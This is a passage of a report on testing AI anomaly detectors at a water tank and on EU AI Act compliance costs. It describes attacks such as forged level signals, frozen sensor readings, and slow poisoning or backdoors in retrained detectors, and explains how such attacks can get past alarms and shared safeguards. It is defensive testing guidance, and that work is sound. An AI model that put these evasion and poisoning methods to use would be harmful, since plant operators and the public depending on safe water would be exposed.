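| Low-fidelity simulation: a few equations for the tank and pump | Which attacks bring the water near a dangerous level | Controller faults, delays, people | Engineers copy live plant data to a poorly protected computer |
| Virtual controller: the PLC's program on an ordinary computer | Programming errors, wrong alarm limits, rejected commands | Sticking valves, worn pumps, electrical faults | Someone connects it to the live network, and it sends commands to the real pump |
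| Hardware in the loop: a real PLC connected to a simulated tank | Real delays, old values left in memory, operators' reactions | The site's own wiring, pipes and sensors | One attack leaves the rig in an abnormal state that distorts the next test |
| Limited production use: the model reads live data | False alarms on real data, natural wear, unusual days | How the controls respond to an attack | False alarms distract staff; the new data link gives intruders a way in |

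The early stages are fast, so testers can try thousands of attacks overnight and save the most damaging ones for later stages. *Closing the Applied Cybersecurity Gap in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) simulates each water network twice, with and without the attack, so that any difference between the runs comes from the attack. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend virtual controllers when physical effects don't need modelling. Testers can use them to check whether an alarm reaches the operator's screen, but not to measure how long a heavy pump takes to stop.

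Hardware-in-the-loop rigs can be large. HAI, one of the testbeds in *Physics-Attested Federated Learning*, combines power generation, a boiler and turbine, and water treatment. A rig for one tank would probably need only a spare PLC running the same program, a copy of the operator's screen and a computer that simulates the water.

In limited production use, testers can send the model a one-way copy of the live data and forge readings in that copy, but they shouldn't forge a signal that controls a working pump. This way, the pump still follows the true readings while the testers see whether the alarm sounds. CISA and ASD's ACSC also prefer this kind of connection because it gives the AI no permanent route into the control network.

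### Attacks on a working water plant

In 2016 and 2017, the Singapore University of Technology and Design invited outside teams to attack its SWaT plant while other teams tried to detect the attacks. Adepu and Mathur (2018) report in *Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest* how their own detector performed. The detector uses hand-written rules about the physical process instead of machine learning. One rule raises an alarm if a pump keeps running when the pressure across a filter is too high.

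Adepu and Mathur had already tried 37 attacks themselves, and the detector had caught 33 (89%). In 2016, six outside teams each had 12 hours to study the plant and three hours to attack it. The detector caught 10 of their 18 attacks (56%). Six of the eight it missed, including one that turned the operator's screen grey, didn't disturb the water treatment while the organisers were watching. Adepu and Mathur then added more rules to the detector, and in 2017 it caught 21 of 31 attacks by five teams (68%).

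They say their own result differed from the outsiders' because the kinds of attack were different. Engineers who attack a detector they built themselves should therefore expect the score to overstate its performance. The event's judges recorded only attacks that achieved their goal, so nobody knows how many false alarms sounded during the failed attempts.

In 2017 the researchers also ran the same rules on a separate computer that read its data from the historian.

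| Target in 2017 | Attacks | Caught by rules inside the PLCs | Caught by the same rules at the historian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pumps, valves, pressure, tank levels and chemical dosing | 16 | 14 | 14 |
| Data in the historian | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Operator screens and SCADA | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| PLC communications | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Remote input/output units | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The rules inside the PLCs missed the attacks on the historian because the falsified data never reached the PLCs. A detector's score therefore depends on where the plant installs it, and a test on exported files can't measure this effect.

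Neither version caught an attack on the remote input/output units, which pass the sensors' signals to the PLCs. When attackers interrupted those signals, the PLC kept controlling the plant with the last values in its memory. The detection rules checked the same old values, so they raised no alarm. These attacks lasted only a few seconds, and Adepu and Mathur think longer ones would probably have been detected. A learned detector that reads the PLC's memory would have the same problem, but a simple simulator would hide it by giving the detector a fresh reading every time.

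The event also shows how much work a physical test involves. After each team finished, the operator had to reset the communications, stabilise the process, return pumps and valves to normal, and restore the historian and SCADA servers. A test can also damage equipment. In a demonstration, Adepu and Mathur froze a tank's reported level at 790 millimetres while the real level fell. A pump then ran dry and became noisy, and would eventually have overheated. They note that a mechanical cut-off would prevent the damage, so testers should install one before attempting this kind of attack.

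### Exercises in 2025 and 2026

The Singapore event has grown into an annual competition called CISS. Ten teams reached the 2025 finals, and iTrust's *CISS 2025 Finals Briefing* (2025) lists assessing defence technologies among the competition's aims. The winners took part remotely but had access to the real systems in the laboratory, according to HM SecLab's *CISS 2025 Finals ICS CTF* (2025). In the September 2026 scenario, described in iTrust's *CISS 2026*, teams had to disable EPIC, an electric power testbed, and then manipulate a ship's systems. Competitions like this reward attacks that work within a few days, so they don't test slow poisoning.

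*StealthCup* (2025) describes a competition in which teams try to reach assigned goals while triggering as few alarms as possible. Each team attacks its own copy of the network, so the results are comparable. The exercise measures detection but not response, because the organisers turn off automatic blocking.

Adepu and Mathur also leave open what operators should do once an alarm sounds. *A Modular Cyber Range Platform for Smart Energy Systems* (2026) comes closer to addressing this. A red team attacks a simulated solar power plant, a blue team detects the attacks and responds, and a green team acts as the plant's engineers, who have to tell an attack from a routine fluctuation. The organisers score the blue team on speed, accuracy, response and communication with the engineers. They haven't yet tested whether performance in the exercise predicts how real staff behave.

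### Safeguards that share a sensor

Suppose the tank's detector and the PLC's automatic stop each fail in one of 100 dangerous events. If the failures are independent, both safeguards fail together about once in 10,000 events. But if a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from the level sensor they share, both fail about once in 1,000 events. An attacker who forges a level signal that gets past the detector defeats both safeguards every time.

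| Safeguard | Source of its reading | If someone forges the level signal | If an intruder controls the PLC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PLC stops the pump at 4 m | Level sensor | Fails | Fails |
| High-level alarm in SCADA | Level sensor, through the PLC | Fails | Fails |
| Anomaly detector | Level, pressure and flow, through the PLC | Works if the error is large enough | Fails if the forged signals agree |
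| Float switch that signals the PLC | Float | Works | Fails |
| Float switch that cuts the pump's power | Float | Works | Works |

Both kinds of float switch might have the same label on a plant diagram, so testers have to follow the cable from the switch to the equipment it stops. On the rig, they should then disconnect one component at a time (a sensor, the input/output unit, the PLC, a power supply) and note every safeguard that stops working. A technician can easily check the real float switch by lifting the float by hand while the water is low and the pump is running. The pump should stop even though the PLC is still sending the run command.

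Operators who see only the SCADA screen depend on the same data as the AI system. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise training operators to check the system's output against other sources, such as separate vibration or temperature sensors and their own senses.

### Testing the fallback

CISA and ASD's ACSC tell operators to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, for example when a model's output falls below a performance or safety limit. A threshold based only on the model's own output can fail along with the model. A poisoned detector produces small residuals, so a rule that turns it off when residuals are large would never trigger.

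At the tank, the software could switch off the detector when the level sensor and a separate gauge differ by more than 10 centimetres for 30 seconds, or when the detector has produced no result for 30 seconds. Testers should try differences of 9 and 11 centimetres, and a difference that comes and goes every 20 seconds. They should also check that the detector stays off until a person approves its return. An attacker may trigger the fallback on purpose, so the plant must be able to run on it for a long time. A fallback can also perform worse than the AI it replaces, even while that AI is under attack, as the fixed timetable did at the simulated Cologne junction.

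Switching from the AI to the conventional program can itself cause damage if the AI controls equipment. For example, if the model runs a pump at 40% speed and the conventional program starts at 100%, the sudden increase can send a pressure surge through the pipes. Testers should therefore measure the pressure during the switch as well as how long the switch takes.

### Running the plant by hand

If the detector alone is unreliable, operators can return the tank to PLC control and ordinary alarms. If an intruder may have control of the PLC or SCADA, operators have to run the pump manually.

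Only 15% of respondents to a survey cited by the OT Cyber Coalition said they could fully sustain manual operations beyond 48 hours, according to *New report urges stronger OT security* (The IT Nerd, 2026). The coalition's industry report from November 2026, *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, argues that US policy on AI security should make resilience a central aim.

The figure comes from the SANS Institute, which sells cybersecurity training. According to *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026), SANS asked 696 practitioners whether their critical processes could sustain safe production by hand, without central control systems, for more than 48 hours. Another 34% said they were partially capable, and 40% didn't know. Seven security vendors sponsored the survey, according to *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* (Hinton, 2026). The answers are respondents' opinions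 of their own plants, and they concern the loss of central control, not the loss of an AI model. The 40% who didn't know are perhaps the most useful result for a tester, because a drill would show whether their plants could run by hand.

In an earlier SANS survey, from 2023, 56% of organisations had documented and practised a plan for operating in a reduced or manual mode during a cyber incident. The survey question was different, so the two figures don't show a decline. A company can have practised a plan for one afternoon without knowing whether it would work for two days.

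Running the tank by hand for two days is hard because someone has to switch the pump on or off about 58 times. The water takes 67 minutes to fall from 4 metres to 2 with the pump off, and 33 minutes to rise again with it on. A company with 12 such tanks would have to fill 72 eight-hour shifts over the two days if each tank needed its own technician.

Forty-eight hours may also be too short a target. Hinton reports that in 31% of the ransomware incidents in the SANS survey, the facility or system was down for eight to 30 days. CISA's CI Fortify initiative, launched in May 2026, aims for services that can run for weeks or months without outside networks, according to SecurityWeek. The law firm Crowell notes that CISA wants operators to practise switching to manual operation in exercises and drills, as well as document the procedure.

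Many drills leave out the plant managers and frontline operators who would do the work. Zorz reports that security leaders require them in only 58% of their tabletop exercises (discussions of an imagined attack), compared with 83% for office IT security staff. A sensible first drill covers one tank during the day, with the automatic controls ready to take over again. Later drills can add a night shift and more tanks.

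### From a forged reading to a safe state

The times in the trial below are invented. The rig has a real PLC, a simulated tank and an operator who doesn't know when the attack will begin. The detector runs every ten seconds with an alarm limit of 0.1 metres, and a float switch at 4.25 metres cuts the pump's power directly. The attacker forges only the level signal, which stays just below 4 metres while the water rises by 1 millimetre a second.

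| Minutes and seconds | Event | True level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0:00 | The forgery begins | 4.00 m |
| 1:40 | The error reaches the alarm limit | 4.10 m |
| 1:48 | The detector's next calculation finds the error | 4.11 m |
| 1:51 | The alarm appears on the operator's screen | 4.11 m |
| 2:36 | The operator notices the alarm | 4.16 m |
| 3:21 | The operator compares the level with the pressure and decides to stop the pump | 4.20 m |
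| 3:29 | The operator switches the pump to manual and sends the stop command | 4.21 m |
| 3:34 | The pump stops | 4.21 m |
| 45:00 | A technician at the tank measures the level with a stick | 2.97 m |
| 52:00 | The technician takes over the pump by hand | 2.76 m |

The last two times come from a separate drill at the real tank, without an attack. The pump stopped after 214 seconds, within the 300 seconds the specification allows, but the plant wasn't yet in a safe state because the town kept using water and nobody could trust the level sensor to show when the pump should start again. From 4.21 metres, the water takes about 94 minutes to fall to the dangerous low level of 1.4 metres. The technician took over 45 minutes before that point. With a 90-minute drive starting when the pump stopped, the technician would have taken over about three minutes too late.

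The operator's switch to manual also mattered because, in automatic mode, the PLC would have kept following the false signal, and the attacker could have restarted the pump by reporting a level of 2 metres.

Testers should then repeat the trial with parts of the system missing. If the operator ignores the alarm, the float switch cuts the power after 250 seconds and the pump stops with the water just under 4.26 metres. The same happens if an intruder in the PLC forges all three signals so that no alarm sounds. But if the float switch only signals the PLC, the intruder can make the PLC ignore it. The water then passes 4.3 metres after 300 seconds and reaches the rim after 500 seconds.

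### What to repeat after deployment

Retraining the model can change these times, even if the new training data passed its checks. Suppose the retrained model expects water levels 3 centimetres lower than before. The forgery then has to grow for another 30 seconds before the alarm sounds, and the pump stops after 244 seconds, with the water less than a centimetre below the float switch. The plant still passes, but it has lost most of its margin for a slow operator. When testers replay the stored attacks after retraining, they should record the stopping time as well as whether the detector raised an alarm. They should run a new full trial after a change to the PLC's program, the wiring or the alarm screen.

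Between retrainings, a separate gauge can reveal slow changes. It must not send its readings through the same PLC, or an intruder could forge both. A cumulative sum, a standard method in quality control, adds up differences that are too small to exceed a daily limit:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + dₜ − k)

Here dₜ is how far the level sensor reads below the gauge on day t, and k is the difference the engineers accept as normal. With k at 1 centimetre, a sensor that reads 2 centimetres low adds 1 to the sum every day. If the alarm sounds when the sum exceeds 5, it sounds on the sixth day. An attacker who increases the error by only 1 centimetre a month stays hidden for the first month but is detected in the second. A second sum can detect readings that are too high.

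Ordinary sensor drift also sets off this alarm, so staff should save the readings as evidence before they recalibrate anything. CISA and ASD's ACSC also recommend logging the model's inputs and outputs under its own identity, so investigators can tell the model's actions from a person's.

Stored attacks gradually become less useful because engineers adjust the system until it passes them. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend regular red-team exercises, in which testers look for new ways to break in. SC Media's *CISA red team finds critical infrastructure vulnerabilities* reports that in August 2026 CISA published results from its red-team tests at two organisations, one of them in the water sector. These tests covered conventional security, not AI models. According to eWEEK's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* (2026), one security team stopped the simulated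 intrusion within minutes, while the other received alerts but largely let the attack continue. A red-team report on the tank should likewise give the time of each alarm and what the operator did next.

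## What testing costs compared with documentation

For a single model, attack tests usually cost more than documentation. Documentation can cost more if the company also has to set up a quality-management system, which is the set of procedures and records it uses to control its own work. Almost all published figures are estimates because the EU's rules for infrastructure AI don't apply until December 2027. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, also describes delays in publishing the standards that would specify what work companies need to pay for.

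### Where one cost ends and the other begins

Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, divide compliance work into controls and tests. Controls include governance, documentation, quality procedures and tamper-evident logs. Tests, such as red teaming, measure how a system behaves. Buscemi and colleagues consider both necessary because controls establish who is accountable and tests supply the evidence.

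Documentation and testing are harder to separate in a plant. Buscemi and colleagues class a handover to a human operator as a control, which an assessor confirms by checking that the mechanism exists. At the drinking-water tank, finding out whether the handover works takes a drill in which someone runs the pump by hand.

Testing and documentation costs also overlap, because the AI Act's technical file, which describes a high-risk system and how its provider developed it, must contain test logs and signed test reports. In the budget below, running a test and saving the raw results count as testing, while writing up the results for the file counts as documentation.

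### The 2021 estimate for the European Commission

The best-known figures come from *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), led by CEPS, a think tank in Brussels. The study puts the yearly cost of compliance at €29,277 for an average AI system worth €170,000.

| Requirement | Staff time | Other costs | Total |
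| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | 86 hours | None | €2,763 |
| Documents and record-keeping | 37 hours | €3,200 for a part-time data officer | €4,390 |
| Information for users | 113 hours | None | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | 27 hours | €6,400 for a part-time data scientist, €500 for software | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | 79 hours | €3,200 for a part-time data scientist, €5,000 for outside security testing | €10,733 |

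Testing for robustness and accuracy costs more than twice as much as documents and record-keeping. Information for users is also mostly writing, since it covers instructions, limitations and answers to queries. Including it brings the cost of paperwork to €8,017, about €2,700 less than testing. The paperwork takes almost twice as many staff hours as testing, and testing costs more in this estimate only because of the outside security testers.

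Renda and colleagues estimated the hours by splitting each requirement into tasks such as filling in forms or holding meetings, rating their difficulty and looking up standard times in German government tables. They then multiplied the hours by €32, the average hourly wage in the EU's information and communication sector. Experts at the study's workshop called that wage too low for AI specialists. If all staff cost twice as much, robustness and accuracy would cost about €16,500 and the two kinds of paperwork about €16,000.

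Dutch officials developed this method to measure administrative burdens, and it suits paperwork better than testing. A form takes roughly the same time to fill in whatever the answers are, but after a failed test, engineers have to change the model, retrain it and test it again. The study allows 40 hours a year for all robustness work, which includes reading the requirements, listing threats, attacking the model with adversarial inputs, consulting outside experts and trying the system in real-world conditions. Forty hours might cover a few attacks on stored readings, but not a trial with a real PLC, an operator and a float switch.

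The estimate also predates the final Act. It leaves out legal advice, for which companies and advisers quoted between €250 and €1,600 an hour. Companies mostly expected to need lawyers for training data, record-keeping and information for users, so legal fees would add more to the cost of documentation than to the cost of testing. Eleven hours of legal advice on documentation, at the lowest rate, would close the €2,700 gap between the two.

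### Quality management can reverse the order

Renda and colleagues estimated quality management separately, for a company with 100 employees that brings one product to market. The table shows the one-off costs. (The study's own table has the two column headings the wrong way round, but its text makes clear which is which.)

| Item | New system | Upgrade of an existing system |
| --- | --- | --- |
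| Set up or upgrade quality management | €80,100–160,100 | €5,380 |
| Train staff | €1,600 | €1,070 |
| Outside audit of quality management | €32,550–65,100 | €32,550–65,100 |
| Set up information-security management | €30,000 | €30,000 |
| Outside audit of information security | €32,550 | €32,550 |
| Compile evidence for the auditors | €3,200 | €3,200 |
| Product file and its outside review | €13,000–37,500 | €13,000–37,500 |
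| Total | €193,000–330,050 | €117,750–174,800 |

Maintaining the system costs another €71,400 a year, which pays for one full-time employee and an annual audit. The €10,733 for robustness and accuracy is small compared with these amounts.

The evidence for these figures is thin. They come from interviews with one health software specialist at Philips, who described a medical device maker. Six of the 11 respondents to a workshop survey considered them the most realistic estimates. Some of the money also pays for protection as well as documentation, because better information security could keep an intruder out of the data historian.

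A water company that builds its own detector could avoid part of the cost, because Article 43 of the final EU AI Act lets providers of infrastructure AI assess their own systems instead of paying an outside body to certify them. Without the audits and outside review, a new system costs between €124,900 and €224,900, including the product file.

Think tanks argued publicly over whether these costs belong in the total. The Center for Data Innovation, a critic of the Act, calculated in 2021 that it would cost European businesses €10.9 billion a year by 2025 and €31 billion over five years. CEPS objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that its critics had apparently applied its 17% compliance cost to all spending on AI, although it expected only about a tenth of systems to be high-risk. It added that companies already do some of the required work, and that only a company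 with no quality-management system would pay the full cost of one.

Commission staff said that including the cost of quality management would be misleading because most AI companies already have it, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021). That is a fair objection to counting the €80,100 or more for setting up a system, but the Commission's own study estimated that companies that already have one would face costs of €117,750 or more, mostly for information security and audits.

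### Estimates since 2021

Consultants later tested the CEPS method on a model company with 150 employees and €23.2 million in revenue. In *The AI Act*, Pellegrino, Mancini and colleagues found that, by this method, compliance would cost the company about €4 million a year and require 71 full-time staff, almost half its workforce. They blamed the method for scaling costs with the value of AI sales, which include services that have little to do with compliance.

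Their own estimate was €301,200, made up of €146,400 for software platforms and quality management, €138,000 for compliance work and €16,800 for conformity assessment. They assumed that compliance work costs 4% of research and development spending, so that figure isn't based on a count of actual tasks. They also treated CEPS's €71,400 as a software subscription, although most of it is a salary. If robustness takes the same share of compliance work as of staff hours in the CEPS study, it accounts for about €32,000 of the total.

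A 2025 industry estimate is almost identical. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* cites the German AI Association's figure of €300,000 a year, with more than €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for staff. Neither amount shows how much a company would spend attacking its own model.

The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) forecasts that the 2025 Digital Omnibus package could save businesses up to €1.34 billion a year in administrative costs, plus a one-time €1.04 billion. Those sums include savings from changes to data and privacy law. eeNews Europe's *EU digital package promises €155b in savings* reports that simpler documentation should save smaller companies €225 million a year. These forecasts cover savings on paperwork, so a utility can't use them to set a testing budget.

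### Computing, specialists, rigs and downtime

Computing is often the cheapest part of a test. In the poisoning experiments by Kravchik and colleagues, each round of poisoning and retraining took 28 to 84 seconds on a small rented cloud machine. With a limit of 300 rounds, the longest possible run takes about seven hours and costs around €0.70, assuming a rental price of €0.10 an hour.

A thorough test of seven attacks, four window lengths and two poisoning methods, with each combination repeated five times, needs 280 runs. These would take at most 1,960 machine-hours and cost just under €200. One machine would need 82 days, but 41 machines could finish in two days for the same price. But these timings come from small models of artificial signals. If each round took 100 times as long for a plant's full model, the test would cost almost €20,000, so engineers should time one round before they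 plan the rest.

Specialists cost more. Renda and colleagues put a penetration test, in which a hired tester tries to break into a system, at €5,000 to €10,000, and a red team at about €200 an hour. They allow for 30 hours of red teaming, which would cost €6,000, but enter €5,000. These prices are for ordinary security work, and a tester who can also poison a model and understands equipment such as pumps will probably charge more.

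The study also gives the prices of two government security certifications for IT products, which suggest what a limited independent evaluation costs. The French scheme costs €25,000 to €35,000 and takes about three months. The Dutch one costs €40,000 on average and takes up to two months. Both prices include paperwork, and neither scheme covers a physical process.

Time on a test rig is expensive because a real controller can't run faster than real time. If each trial takes 20 minutes and resetting the rig takes another ten, testing 200 attacks would take 100 hours. Staffing the rig with three people at an assumed €60 an hour each would then cost €18,000. If the testers first used a simulator to find the 20 most damaging attacks, the trials on the rig would cost €1,800.

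The price of the test rig is very uncertain. In their comparison with other products, Renda and colleagues found testing costs from €100 to €1 million, depending on the equipment. They settled on an average of €10,000 for a company that already owns the equipment it needs. The workshop's experts didn't endorse that figure and suggested that AI tests might cost more because no common procedures existed.

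Downtime should cost little at the tank, because testers forge readings only on a test rig or in a copy of the live data. It costs more when a test requires equipment to stop. A 100-megawatt power station that stops for a day loses €144,000 in sales at an assumed price of €60 per megawatt-hour, although it saves fuel. A utility can avoid most of this loss by testing during planned maintenance.

### A budget for the tank's detector

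The budget below is for a water company that trains its own detector and retrains it every month. The company's staff cost €60 an hour including overheads, and outside testers cost €200 an hour, the rate Renda and colleagues give. The hours and equipment prices are assumptions, except where the text names a source. In the low case, the company has a spare PLC and a working quality-management system. In the high case, it has neither and tests more thoroughly.

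| One-off cost | Low | High |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hazards, attackers and pass marks | €2,400 (40 hours) | €7,200 (120 hours) |
| Attacks on the model by the company's staff | €4,800 (80 hours) | €9,600 (160 hours) |
| Outside security tester | €6,000 (30 hours) | €30,000 (150 hours) |
| Computing | €200 | €2,000 |
| Test rig | €5,000 | €60,000 |
| Trials on the rig | €4,320 (72 hours) | €24,000 (400 hours) |
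| Manual drill at the real tank | €960 (16 hours) | €5,760 (96 hours) |
| Tank out of service | €0 | €5,000 |
| **All testing** | **€23,680** | **€143,560** |
| Technical file | €9,000 (150 hours) | €30,000 |
| Policies, access lists and logging procedures | €2,400 (40 hours) | €9,600 (160 hours) |
| **All documentation, without quality management** | **€11,400** | **€39,600** |
| New quality-management system | €0 | €194,900 |

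The 150 hours for the technical file come from Renda and colleagues. They took the figure from a European Commission publication that gives the time needed to document a laptop. The €30,000 is the top of their range for a product file. The €194,900 is their highest estimate for a new system, excluding the product file, the audits and the outside review.

| Yearly cost | Low | High |
| --- | --- | --- |
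| Checks at 12 retrainings | €1,440 (24 hours) | €11,520 (192 hours) |
| Weekly measurements with a stick | €1,560 (26 hours) | €6,240 (104 hours) |
| Repeat trials on the rig | €1,440 (24 hours) | €24,000 (400 hours) |
| Outside security tester | €0 | €16,000 (80 hours) |
| Manual drill | €960 (16 hours) | €5,760 (96 hours) |
| Computing | €100 | €1,000 |
| **All testing** | **€5,500** | **€64,520** |
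| Records of 12 retrainings | €720 (12 hours) | €5,760 (96 hours) |
| Review of the file and policies | €2,400 (40 hours) | €7,200 (120 hours) |
| **All documentation, without quality management** | **€3,120** | **€12,960** |
| Employee in charge of quality management | €0 | €62,400 |

Over five years, testing costs about €51,000 and documentation €27,000 in the low case. In the high case, testing costs about €466,000. Documentation costs €104,000 without quality management and €611,000 with it.

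Documentation costs more than testing only if the company charges the whole quality-management system to one model. If it has two such models and splits the cost between them, documentation comes to about €358,000 per model, which is again less than testing. Documentation is therefore the larger expense mainly for a small company with a single high-risk model. That company may buy a detector instead, in which case the vendor becomes the provider and takes on most of these duties.

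### Costs that recur and costs that operators can share

Each retraining costs €180 in the low case, €120 for tests and €60 for records, and €1,440 in the high case. At the high cost, a company that retrained every week would pay about €75,000 a year, compared with €17,280 for monthly and €5,760 for quarterly retraining.

Software can replay the stored attacks and compare the new model with the approved one, so people only have to examine the failures. This is why the low case includes only two hours of checks per retraining. The hazard analysis and the rig are one-time costs unless the plant changes. The full trials have to be repeated after changes to the controls, and a company that makes several such changes a year could spend more than the high case.

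Utilities can share the equipment and software for attack tests. If ten companies with the same type of PLC bought one €60,000 rig together, each would pay €6,000, and its one-off testing cost in the high case would fall from €143,560 to €89,560. They could also share the attack programs and the tank simulator, and a vendor could test its pre-trained model once for all its customers. Each company would still have to measure its own water levels, list who can write to its historian and drill its own operators.

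Pellegrino and colleagues assumed nearly the opposite, that publicly funded innovation hubs could take over all record-keeping and half the work of informing users, but none of the robustness work. Under that assumption, their estimate falls from €301,200 to €229,444. This division makes little sense for a plant. A hub can supply templates, but it can't know who changed last month's level readings. It could, however, run the same set of attacks for many companies. Pellegrino and colleagues also expected EU-funded testing facilities to serve small companies free of charge, but they didn't include savings on robustness in their total.

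Sharing test results creates a security risk, because a list of attacks that worked at ten water companies would help an attacker. Companies can share the attack programs freely and still keep their results private.

### Whether to pay for paperwork or tests first

There is a good case for putting documentation before testing, because it is cheap and an auditor can check it without touching the plant. Without a record of model versions, nobody can tell whether the detector in service is the one that passed the tests. Some records, such as the data historian's change log, can also expose an attack directly.

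But a file can be complete and truthful even when the model it describes is poisoned. The file for the detector that learned to expect readings 12 centimetres too low could correctly list the sensor, the training period, the engineers who approved the data and the rate of false alarms. None of this would reveal the danger, but a comparison with independently measured levels would.

Some participants in the CEPS study suggested that if an AI product's outputs are good enough, an assessor can infer that its training data met the requirements. This inference fails when the product has a backdoor. A company that suspects a backdoor has to investigate who could have planted it, and for that it needs records of the data and of everyone who could change it.

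The Commission told Tech Monitor that companies would have to ensure robustness and accuracy to sell their products even without a law, so this is already part of their normal costs. Ben Mueller, who wrote the Center for Data Innovation's report, replied that, if so, there was less need for the law. The Commission answered that it couldn't leave safety and fundamental rights to companies' good will.

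Its first argument is more convincing for accuracy than for resistance to attacks. Customers soon notice a detector that raises false alarms every day, but a poisoned detector can work perfectly until an attacker exploits the weakness. Competition therefore gives vendors little reason to pay for poisoning tests unless buyers demand the results.

A company with only €5,000 to spend could divide it like this, at the same €60 an hour:

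| Work | Cost |
| --- | --- |
| List who can change the data and model, and store a copy of both | €1,200 (20 hours) |
| Measure the water level with a stick every week for a year | €1,560 (26 hours) |
| Compare the detector's predictions with those measurements | €480 (8 hours) |
| Lift the float switch by hand and check that the pump stops | €240 (4 hours) |
| Run ten simple attacks in a simulator | €1,440 (24 hours) |

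About a quarter of the money goes to documentation. The access list comes first because the testers need it to see which attacks are possible. The documentation work requires no rig or outside specialist, and it could reveal a gradual shift in the level readings and a float switch that doesn't work.

How much more to spend depends on what a failure would cost. Averaged over five years, the low testing budget costs about €10,200 a year and the high one €93,200. Assuming a flood at the tank would cost €500,000, the low budget pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of a flood by two percentage points. The high budget would have to lower it by almost 19 points, which is implausible for a tank with a float switch that cuts the pump's power. For a model that controls chemical dosing, where contaminated water might cost €20 million, a reduction of half a percentage point would justify the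 high budget.
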